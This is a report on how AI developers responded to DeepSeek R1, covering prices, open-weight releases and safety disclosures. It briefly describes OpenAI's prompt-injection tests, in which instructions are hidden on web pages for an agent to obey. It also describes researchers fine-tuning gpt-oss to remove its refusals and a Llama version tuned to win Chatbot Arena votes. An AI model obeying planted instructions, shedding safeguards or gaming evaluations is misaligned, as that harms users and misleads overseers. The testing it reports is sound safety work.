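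Deep research was the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium risk for cybersecurity. One red teamer used it to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also tested "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions on a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. Before OpenAI added protections, the worst result in one set of tests was 5 successful attacks in 27 attempts (18.5%). Afterwards, the worst was 1 in 38 (2.6%), although these samples are small.

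Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether R1 made the company launch deep research sooner. Mowshowitz suspected it did but stressed that this was unconfirmed. OpenAI had announced a launch date for o3-mini but not for deep research, so there is no planned date to compare with the actual one. OpenAI can't have built the product in response to R1, because training a model to browse takes longer than the 13 days between the two releases. One early tester had been using deep research since 31 January, so a working version existed by then.

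Still, deep research fits Altman's promise better than o3-mini does. OpenAI released it within a week of his post, to a small group of users and before its system card was ready. The company may have planned all along to start with a small group, but it had published o3-mini's system card on launch day that same week. If OpenAI did hurry, the clearest consequence was that the public had to take its word about the tests for three weeks. Complaints about the tests themselves came in April, when a report said OpenAI was giving testers less time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, replied that it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to TechBriefly (2025).

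### The claim that DeepSeek had copied

OpenAI offered another explanation for R1's low cost. In the last week of January, it said it was working with Microsoft to identify two accounts that might have "distilled" its models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI's terms allow customers to do this unless they use the results to build a competing model.

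An OpenAI spokesperson said that companies based in China, "and others", were constantly trying to distil leading American models, but didn't name DeepSeek. But David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done so, as Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users* reported.

The suggestion that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models changed what R1's low cost seemed to show. If so, OpenAI had paid for part of R1's development, and the $6 million figure left out even more than critics thought. It would also mean that a company could cheaply get close to the leader by learning from its models, but would struggle to overtake it.

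Even if DeepSeek did distill OpenAI's models, that might explain little of R1's reasoning ability. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental version, learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, which doesn't require another company's model. OpenAI's o1 hid most of its reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied it. Distillation could have helped more with V3, the base model, or with the readable examples that DeepSeek added later. As Scientific American reported in September 2025, DeepSeek told reviewers at *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data could contain text written by other AI systems.

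The accusation gave OpenAI a case to make to governments and a reason to police its accounts, but it didn't make o1 more attractive, because customers could still download R1 and pay less for it even if OpenAI was right.

R1 showed users its full chain of thought. On 31 January, OpenAI's staff said they would soon show a more detailed version of their own models' reasoning, and they gave R1 some credit for changing their minds. They said distillation made this difficult, because showing more of a model's reasoning gives competitors more to train on.

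### The turn to open weights

OpenAI staff answered questions from the public on Reddit within a few hours of the o3-mini launch. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reported that Altman conceded OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". Asked about releasing model weights, he wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy.

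That phrase made headlines, including Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Altman was more guarded in the rest of his answer, which Willison (2025) quotes. He said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the change was "not our current highest priority".

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, according to ActuIA. Fortune (2025) described DeepSeek as the apparent cause, but industry insiders it interviewed also said that businesses wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its rivals caught up. DeepSeek had contributed to both pressures, so the explanations are compatible. R1 probably led OpenAI to settle an internal argument over open models,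 and customer demand gave the company a commercial reason to carry out the decision.

OpenAI then missed two planned release dates for its open-weight model. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reported that Altman postponed the planned June release because the researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". This delay was meant to improve the model.

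Altman announced the second delay in mid-July, a few days before the new launch date. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point when he said "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

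If a hosted model such as o3-mini causes problems, OpenAI can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. Mistakes in an open release are more serious because OpenAI can't take these steps with copies people have already downloaded, so a few extra weeks of testing are more useful.

On 5 August, about three weeks after the cancelled date and more than six months after R1, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, a licence about as permissive as R1's. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model almost matched o4-mini, the successor to o3-mini, on the main reasoning tests. OpenAI published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) the same day.

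### Testing gpt-oss for the worst case

Developers usually test an open model by counting how often it refuses dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all OpenAI researchers, point out that this measures only the model as released, and an attacker can retrain it. They therefore trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b themselves to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

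Before the model's release, OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, to reward it for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a graduate-level science test. Refusals would therefore do little to stop a capable attacker, so OpenAI's case for release had to depend on what the model could do without them.

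For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They also used o3 to insert errors into published laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could search the web, so they blocked sites that contained the solutions.

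They compared the results with those of o3 and the best open-weight models already available, including an updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below High risk in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and scored lower on the team's other three tests. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the updated R1 with web access.

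The extra training hardly helped with cybersecurity. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and remained behind o3. On multi-step attacks against simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. It also did not use the web browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

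Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but didn't advance them substantially. They said this finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and outside experts reviewed the results, according to The Decoder.

When the team compared gpt-oss with other open models, it didn't retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. That makes its finding that gpt-oss added little risk more believable. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because a real attacker might find better methods than OpenAI did. The researchers used fairly simple tools, had no examples of previously unknown software flaws, and didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI also had an interest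 in the result, since it had already announced the model.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI used the July delay for its stated purpose. The study includes biology test results for Moonshot's Kimi K2, which came out only in July, just as OpenAI was postponing its own model, so OpenAI must have run at least part of the comparison around the time of the delay or later. SecureBio's tests omit K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because it had finished its analysis before they came out. OpenAI may also have wanted to see how gpt-oss compared with K2 commercially, but that wouldn't explain the biology tests.

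OpenAI matched R1 most clearly with gpt-oss, releasing open weights of its own after a delay to test them. It could wait partly because its revenue came from ChatGPT and the API, so a few weeks without an open model did it little financial harm. It had less freedom with its main products, because customers could compare o1 with R1 every day.

DeepSeek also made it easier for OpenAI to defend releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI gave more weight than usual to how much gpt-oss would add to existing dangers, and that amount shrinks whenever another developer publishes a capable model. R1 and its successors had already raised the baseline, and gpt-oss raised it further for the next developer. Small increases can add up. If each new open model scored three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, ten releases would raise the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this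 cumulative effect and say developers should also consider the total risk.

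## Google, Anthropic and Meta after DeepSeek R1

Google, Anthropic and Meta each had something different to lose from R1's release. Google already sold models that cost less than R1. Anthropic sold a more expensive model, Claude, that was especially good at writing code. Meta gave its models away, so R1's price mattered less to it than R1's open weights, which threatened Meta's place as the leading developer of models anyone could download.

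### Google's cheaper models

On 5 February 2025, 16 days after R1 came out, Google opened Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, to all developers and previewed a smaller version called Flash-Lite. Google's *Pricing models* gives the price of 2.0 Flash, and Talk Android's *Google Expands Gemini 2.0 Models With Flash, Pro, and Flash-Lite* gives the prices of Flash-Lite and the older 1.5 Flash. The last column is again based on the hypothetical firm that sends 200 million tokens a month in short prompts and receives 100 million.

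| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Month's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompts under 128,000 tokens | $0.075 | $0.30 | $45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, longer prompts | $0.15 | $0.60 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | $60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $0.075 | $0.30 | $45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $329 |

The firm would pay Google less than a fifth of what it paid DeepSeek. The difference in cost was probably even larger in practice, because R1 wrote out its reasoning, while Flash gave concise answers by default to keep costs down (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.0*). R1 was better at hard mathematics, so some customers still had a reason to pay more for it.

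Google had no need to undercut R1 because its prices were already lower, and its pricing of Gemini 2.0 does not look like an attempt to match DeepSeek. For short prompts, 2.0 Flash cost a third more than 1.5 Flash. Google also dropped the higher rate for long prompts, which *Start building with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite* advertised as a 33% saving. A customer switching from 1.5 Flash therefore saved money only if more than a third of its tokens were in long prompts. Flash-Lite cost the same as 1.5 Flash had for short prompts, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite*.

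Its leaders made the same point in public. On Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025), the day before the Flash launch, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai what the news from China meant for the cost of AI. Pichai praised DeepSeek's "tremendous team" and said the Flash models were among the most efficient available, even compared with V3 and R1. According to *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, called the $6 million figure "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He also said that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled Western models, though he gave no details, and that Gemini was more efficient but Google didn't talk about it much.

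Google's prices support part of this account, but outsiders can't infer a model's running costs from its price, and Hassabis gave no training costs that they could compare with DeepSeek's.

Alphabet also kept spending, with about $75 billion of capital investment planned for 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. Pichai argued that falling costs would make more uses of AI worthwhile, and that reasoning models would shift spending further from training models to running them. A more immediate reason to invest was that Alphabet's cloud business had ended 2024 with more demand for AI than it could serve. Google could have used any computing capacity freed by more efficient models to meet that demand.

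### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google's most disputed release that spring was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model. Google launched it on Tuesday 25 March and labelled it "experimental", as it had called Bard an "experiment" two years earlier. At first, only subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month, could use it in the Gemini app. That Saturday, Google opened it to all the app's users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (Li, *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*). Google had still not published a model card, and Transformer noted that the company's announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

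A Google spokesperson first answered the criticism on 2 April, in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the model card was "forthcoming". The tests included "assurance evaluations", conducted by staff outside the team that builds the model.

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It reported that the model broke its content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 3.6 percentage points on text prompts. Google also said that before release it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules on dangerous capabilities, but it gave no results from them and promised a separate report soon.

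Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He thought the missing results suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety testing before the launch, and perhaps still hadn't. Another possible explanation, he said, was that Google had the results but was withholding them until the final version came out (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish one fuller report for each family of models.

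Google published the results on dangerous capabilities on 9 May, 45 days after the launch. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets lower "alert thresholds" as an early warning. In the updated card, Google reported that 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had reached the alert threshold for helping people with cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

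The updated card also suggests what Google may have meant by testing beforehand. When a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the critical level. It wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. Google could therefore have launched 2.5 Pro partly on the basis of tests of an older model and run the full set on 2.5 Pro later. The April card lists the framework tests among those done before release, but the statement of 2 April doesn't mention them, and the May version omits the words "prior to release". Google very probably tested 2.5 Pro for ordinary harmful content before the launch, but it is less clear when it tested for dangerous capabilities.

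### Whether Google broke its promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to report publicly on what their models could do and how they assessed the risks, and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in the assessment. Google had also promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all significant new models more powerful than the current best, and it was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model.

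Google's best defence is that the Seoul commitments set no deadline, and it did publish a card and, in late June, a longer report. The commitments also let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. The "experimental" label is a weaker excuse. Users may expect mistakes from a model with that label, but the label doesn't reduce the risk of making the model available to anyone, which Google did when it dropped the subscription requirement within a week.

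The critics had a stronger case on outside testing. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In April, Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the institute or its American counterpart had tested this one. That made it hard to know whether Google was keeping its promise to explain the role of outsiders.

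On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, who called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name outside testers and the dates of their tests. The first two demands would close the gaps that Google's defence relied on. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was meeting its commitments and that the British institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google took almost five months to give this answer, and its statement included no testing dates.

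Google did sometimes slow down. In May 2025, it announced in the post *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for safety tests on Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro.

### Which rival mattered to Google

Google never said that R1 had changed the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it hadn't announced a date beforehand. It was already working on reasoning models before R1, having released an experimental one in December 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ran up to January 2025, less than 12 weeks before the launch. That is quick, but it doesn't show whether Google was hurrying to beat a competitor, or which one.

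The benchmark table in the April model card compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. R1's scores were seldom close to 2.5 Pro's.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 84.0% | 79.7% | 78.2% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 86.5% | 49.5% | 70.0% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.8% | 49.3% | 70.3% | 49.2% |

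OpenAI was almost level with Google in mathematics and Anthropic was ahead in software, so Google had more to gain by beating them than by beating R1. OpenAI was also competing for the same users. In the week Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that, Transformer wrote, "completely stole the thunder" from Gemini. Google made 2.5 Pro free to everyone a few days later. The timing fits an attempt to win back attention from OpenAI, though Google may simply have found the computing capacity.

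DeepSeek mattered more to Google's investors, who wanted to know whether $75 billion was too much to spend. It may also have strengthened the case for cheap models, which Google kept releasing long after the panic. By September 2026, Google had shipped four Flash models in 106 days while repeatedly delaying its flagship (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*).

Google therefore matched almost nothing that was new about R1. Its prices were already lower than R1's, and it kept its Gemini weights closed and its spending high. It did hurry to make 2.5 Pro available to the public, but more likely because of OpenAI than because of R1.

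### Amodei's case that R1 was on trend

Anthropic's main public response was Amodei's late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argued that DeepSeek had done good engineering but had not changed the economics of AI. Amodei thought that V3, the base model, was the real innovation, and that for the time being several companies could make reasoning models like R1.

Amodei noted that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. His team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that the figure was now about 4, including better hardware and other gains. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay, so on that trend an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He judged that V3 was worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to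 another halving of the cost, so a model like V3 could cost eight times less than Sonnet without departing from the trend.

The same reasoning can be written as a formula:

expected cost of V3 = cost of Sonnet / (yearly fall in cost ^ years elapsed × quality gap)

Amodei said only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The table uses $30 million for that cost and a range of values for his other guesses. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million.

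| Yearly fall in cost | Time elapsed | Quality gap | Expected cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months | 2 times | $3.8 million |
| 4 times | 9 months | 2 times | $5.3 million |
| 4 times | 12 months | none | $7.5 million |
| 2 times | 12 months | 2 times | $7.5 million |
| 1.68 times | 12 months | 2 times | $8.9 million |

Under Amodei's assumptions, V3 cost about what the trend predicted or slightly more. Under less favourable ones, it beat the trend by a quarter to a little over a third. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 beat the trend in every row, by a factor of up to 2.7. That would be impressive, but far smaller than the gap between $6 million and the billions in some headlines. Amodei's conclusion therefore holds even if his numbers are fairly uncertain, as long as Sonnet cost a few tens of millions.

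V3 looks much more unusual next to Meta's models. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, which was at least as good and had taken 2.8 million chip-hours on slightly weaker chips. If training requirements fell fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of about 1.8 in five months, but DeepSeek's figure was 11 times lower than Meta's. This was partly because Meta had chosen a design that took more computation to train. Meta could therefore have had good reason to panic even if Amodei is right that DeepSeek was no cheaper than the trend among the most efficient American companies.

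The essay also barely addressed R1's price, which was what customers noticed. Amodei wrote that prices fall along with training costs, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, cost about ten times less. But R1 cost 27 times less than o1 only four months after OpenAI first sold a model of that kind. If prices fell fourfold a year, they would drop by a factor of only about 1.6 in four months. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had been charging far more than o1 cost to run, because nobody else sold anything comparable. In that case, R1 could threaten OpenAI's margin without any technical breakthrough.

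A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, thought it strange that he never mentioned DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment. The commenter wondered whether the big American companies already knew about the method or whether Amodei was playing it down.

### Export controls as a response to a competitor

Amodei wrote mainly to defend American limits on chip sales to China. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. He argued that a company could hide purchases of that size but not purchases of $100 billion. In his view, R1 showed that China had talented engineers who would do even more with more chips.

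Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing more efficiently. Gregory Allen, the analyst behind the CSIS paper on DeepSeek, told Congress that there was some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to hold back China's AI industry. But he rejected the idea that advanced AI no longer needed huge numbers of chips.

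Both lessons can be partly true, since a shortage can push a company to be more efficient and still limit how large a model it can train. Amodei had a commercial interest in export controls as well as a political one, because they would weaken a rival that Anthropic would otherwise have to compete with on price. However, he had already been calling for stronger controls before R1 came out.

Amodei also connected the controls to safety in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. He said that the more America accelerated, the less time it would have to be careful. If it were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead on making its models safe. If the two countries were level, neither could wait without falling behind. The argument depends on companies using the lead for safety, when they could instead use it to get further ahead of one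 another. Amodei pointed out, however, that American companies, unlike rival countries, could all be bound by the same law.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the old price

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1. It was the company's first model that could reason at length before answering. Anthropic kept the previous model's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and charged for reasoning at the output rate. If the hypothetical firm's questions each needed 4,000 output tokens from either model, the firm would pay $6,600 a month for Claude and $986 for R1.

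Anthropic could hold its price partly because many of its customers were programmers. In Google's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat R1 by 21 points on real software problems, although the companies ran that test with different tools. R1 was 20 points ahead in mathematics. Customers who wanted competition mathematics done cheaply had good reason to leave, but Anthropic didn't depend on their business.

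Amodei had written that companies put efficiency gains into smarter models instead of spending less. The unchanged price also fits that theory, since Anthropic's customers got a better model for the same money. But the theory is convenient for a company that doesn't want to cut prices, and almost any product improvement would fit it.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that open weights were mostly a "red herring". He said a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor, and that Anthropic had seen no evidence of customers preferring a model because its weights were open. He conceded that open models were sometimes more convenient. His evidence came from the market Anthropic served, which leaves out companies that never considered a closed model.

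Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed users its reasoning, as R1 did. Amodei suspected that this feature was why R1 had attracted so much attention. Anthropic did not match R1's price or release the model's weights. It had already been building a reasoning model and had set no public launch date before R1, so there is no good evidence that it hurried the release.

### Meta's war rooms

R1 put Meta in a more awkward position. Meta's Llama models had been the usual choice for developers who wanted open weights, and their openness had helped DeepSeek, which built two of the six smaller versions of R1 on them.

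The technology news site The Information reported in late January that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. Two worked on how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run. A third looked at what data DeepSeek might have used, and the fourth considered redesigning Llama along the lines of DeepSeek's models. Some of Meta's AI leaders reportedly feared that the next Llama would perform worse than DeepSeek's model.

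Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was calm in public. On 24 January, four days after R1's release and before the market fall, he announced that Meta would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. On 29 January, he told investors that it was too early to know how DeepSeek would affect that spending, but that heavy investment would probably remain an advantage because Meta had to serve billions of people. He also said Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances. Three months later, the company raised its forecast to between $64 billion and $72 billion.

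Meta's war rooms were consistent with its spending, because it wanted DeepSeek's efficiency and planned to apply it to a larger supply of chips. It could afford the chips because a cheap rival model didn't threaten its advertising revenue.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, its first models to use a "mixture of experts". This design divides a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed. DeepSeek had taken the design further than most developers. Maverick had 400 billion parameters and used 17 billion for each token, while DeepSeek's V3 had 671 billion and used 37 billion. Meta said Maverick did about as well as a recent version of V3 in reasoning and coding with less than half as many active parameters.

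Not all of Llama 4's design came from the war rooms. Zuckerberg said on 29 January that a small version had already finished pre-training, so Meta must have settled the plan for at least that model before R1. There is also little sign that Meta brought the launch forward. The Information reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice because the models fell short of expectations, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Scout and Maverick were not reasoning models, so Meta still had no direct answer to R1 when it released them.

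For the launch, Meta advertised Maverick's score of 1417 in Chatbot Arena's user vote, which put it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that it had tuned for conversation and that developers couldn't download. It disclosed this in its announcement, but only in small print. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters, and they changed their rules. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

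The gap matters because an open model's appeal is that people can run it themselves. The high score showed that Meta could make a model voters liked, but it gave developers little idea of the model they were getting. Meta was also rumoured to have trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's generative AI work, denied this and blamed uneven early results on the time hosting companies needed to set the models up properly. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

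Llama 4's licence was also more restrictive than R1's, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it. Meta's safety documentation was thin. Kahn and Nolan found Llama 4's model card about as short and general as the one Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro that month, and this lack of detail is more worrying for an open model.

### Meta's retreat from open weights

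Meta had also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but postponed its release that spring. In June 2025, it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group working on superintelligence.

Zuckerberg's view of open models shifted at about the same time. In July 2024, he published an essay arguing that open source was the way forward for AI and that giving Llama away didn't hurt Meta's business. A year later, he wrote that more powerful systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, without publishing its weights.

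Safety may have been a real reason, but Meta also had commercial ones. While it had the best open models, Meta gained influence over the tools that other programmers built, and those programmers improved Llama for free. These benefits shrank once programmers preferred DeepSeek, but rivals could still learn from anything Meta published. R1 started that shift and the poor reception of Llama 4 made it worse, so their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss a week after Zuckerberg's warning, but it was adding a free product to a profitable range of closed ones, while Meta was deciding what to do with its best model.

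Meta at first responded to DeepSeek by releasing new open-weight models with a similar design. It ignored the suggestion that R1 had made its data centres unnecessary, and it never offered a licence as permissive as R1's. A little over a year later, it stopped competing for the lead in open models, at least with its most advanced work.

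## Chinese incumbents and DeepSeek's three price shocks

DeepSeek already had a reputation in China for low prices when it released R1. Its V2 model of May 2024 was so cheap that the country's biggest technology companies cut their own prices or gave models away within 16 days. They faced DeepSeek again after it released R1 in early 2025 and V4 in the spring of 2026. The four incumbents that matter most here are Alibaba, which runs online shops; Baidu, which runs a search engine; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Tencent, which makes video games and owns the messaging app Weixin, whose international version is WeChat. All four also sell cloud computing, renting out servers, storage and software over the internet.

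### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024 at 0.001 yuan per thousand input tokens and 0.002 yuan per thousand output tokens. At the time, Baidu charged 0.12 yuan per thousand output tokens for its Ernie 4.0 model, 60 times as much, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

Five days later, the start-up Zhipu AI cut the input price of one of its models to match DeepSeek's. The four incumbents followed between 15 and 22 May. The input prices below come from KrASIA, BusinessLIVE (2024), Disruption Banking and, for Tencent, the brokerage Futu. The old price of Qwen-Max is calculated from the size of the cut.

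| May 2024 | Developer and model | Old price, yuan per thousand tokens | New price | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 0.005 | 0.001 | 80% |
| 15 | ByteDance Doubao Pro | – | 0.0008 | 99.3% below industry average |
| 21 | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 97% |
| 21 | Alibaba Qwen-Max | about 0.12 | 0.04 | 67% |
| 21 | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | paid | free | 100% |
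| 22 | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | 0.008 | free | 100% |
| 22 | Tencent Hunyuan-Standard | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 55% |
| 22 | Tencent Hunyuan-Pro | 0.1 | 0.03 | 70% |

ByteDance's 99.3% isn't comparable with the other figures because the company measured it against the industry's average price, not an earlier price of its own. Baidu's announcement came four hours after Alibaba's.

The incumbents made their deepest cuts on their lesser models. Baidu made two light versions of Ernie free, but not Ernie 4.0. Alibaba's Qwen-Max still cost 40 times as much as V2 for input after a 67% cut. Deng's *Tencent is latest Chinese tech giant to enter LLM price war* reports that Tencent lowered the input price of Hunyuan-Pro but not the output price. OpenAI similarly kept o1's price after R1 and offered the cheaper o3-mini.

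Sources disagree about who started the price war. KrASIA calls V2 the catalyst, while Deng dates the war from ByteDance's announcement. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought Alibaba was probably responding to ByteDance. These accounts are compatible if DeepSeek set the price, ByteDance undercut it, and the others could not ignore a competitor as large as ByteDance. The least certain part is whether ByteDance was responding to DeepSeek, because it may have planned its price before V2 came out, and Chinese cloud companies had also been cutting prices for months.

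### Why a cloud company can sell a model below cost

A company that builds a product on Alibaba's model will probably also rent Alibaba's servers and store its data there. KrASIA describes the models as a "storefront" for these other services. Suppose a customer sends Qwen-Long 200 million input tokens a month. The price cut lowers its monthly bill from 4,000 yuan to 100. If the cut also persuades the customer to spend 20,000 yuan a month on servers and storage, and Alibaba keeps 20% of that as profit, it earns 4,000 yuan, slightly more than the 3,900 it gave up.

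Cloud companies also have servers that sit idle for part of the day. Running a model on them during those hours costs little beyond electricity, so the companies can earn some money even at a price that doesn't cover the cost of the hardware.

KrASIA estimated that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, could earn a gross margin of more than 70% on a fully used server despite DeepSeek's low prices. Incumbents with less efficient models could have been losing money at the same prices.

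Start-ups had fewer other sources of revenue. Fu Sheng, who runs the app developer Cheetah Mobile, said that big companies were using models to win cloud customers and that start-ups needed a different way to make money (Zheng, 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*). Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI kept its Yi-Large model at 0.02 yuan per thousand tokens, and Lee said that price wars hurt everyone involved. Moonshot AI experimented with letting users tip. Zhipu's 80% cut shows that a start-up could still match DeepSeek.

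### Alibaba's holiday release and Baidu's reversal

Two days after R1 came out in January 2025, ByteDance updated its main model and said the new version beat OpenAI's o1 on the AIME mathematics test. On 29 January, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, which it said outperformed DeepSeek's V3 "almost across the board".

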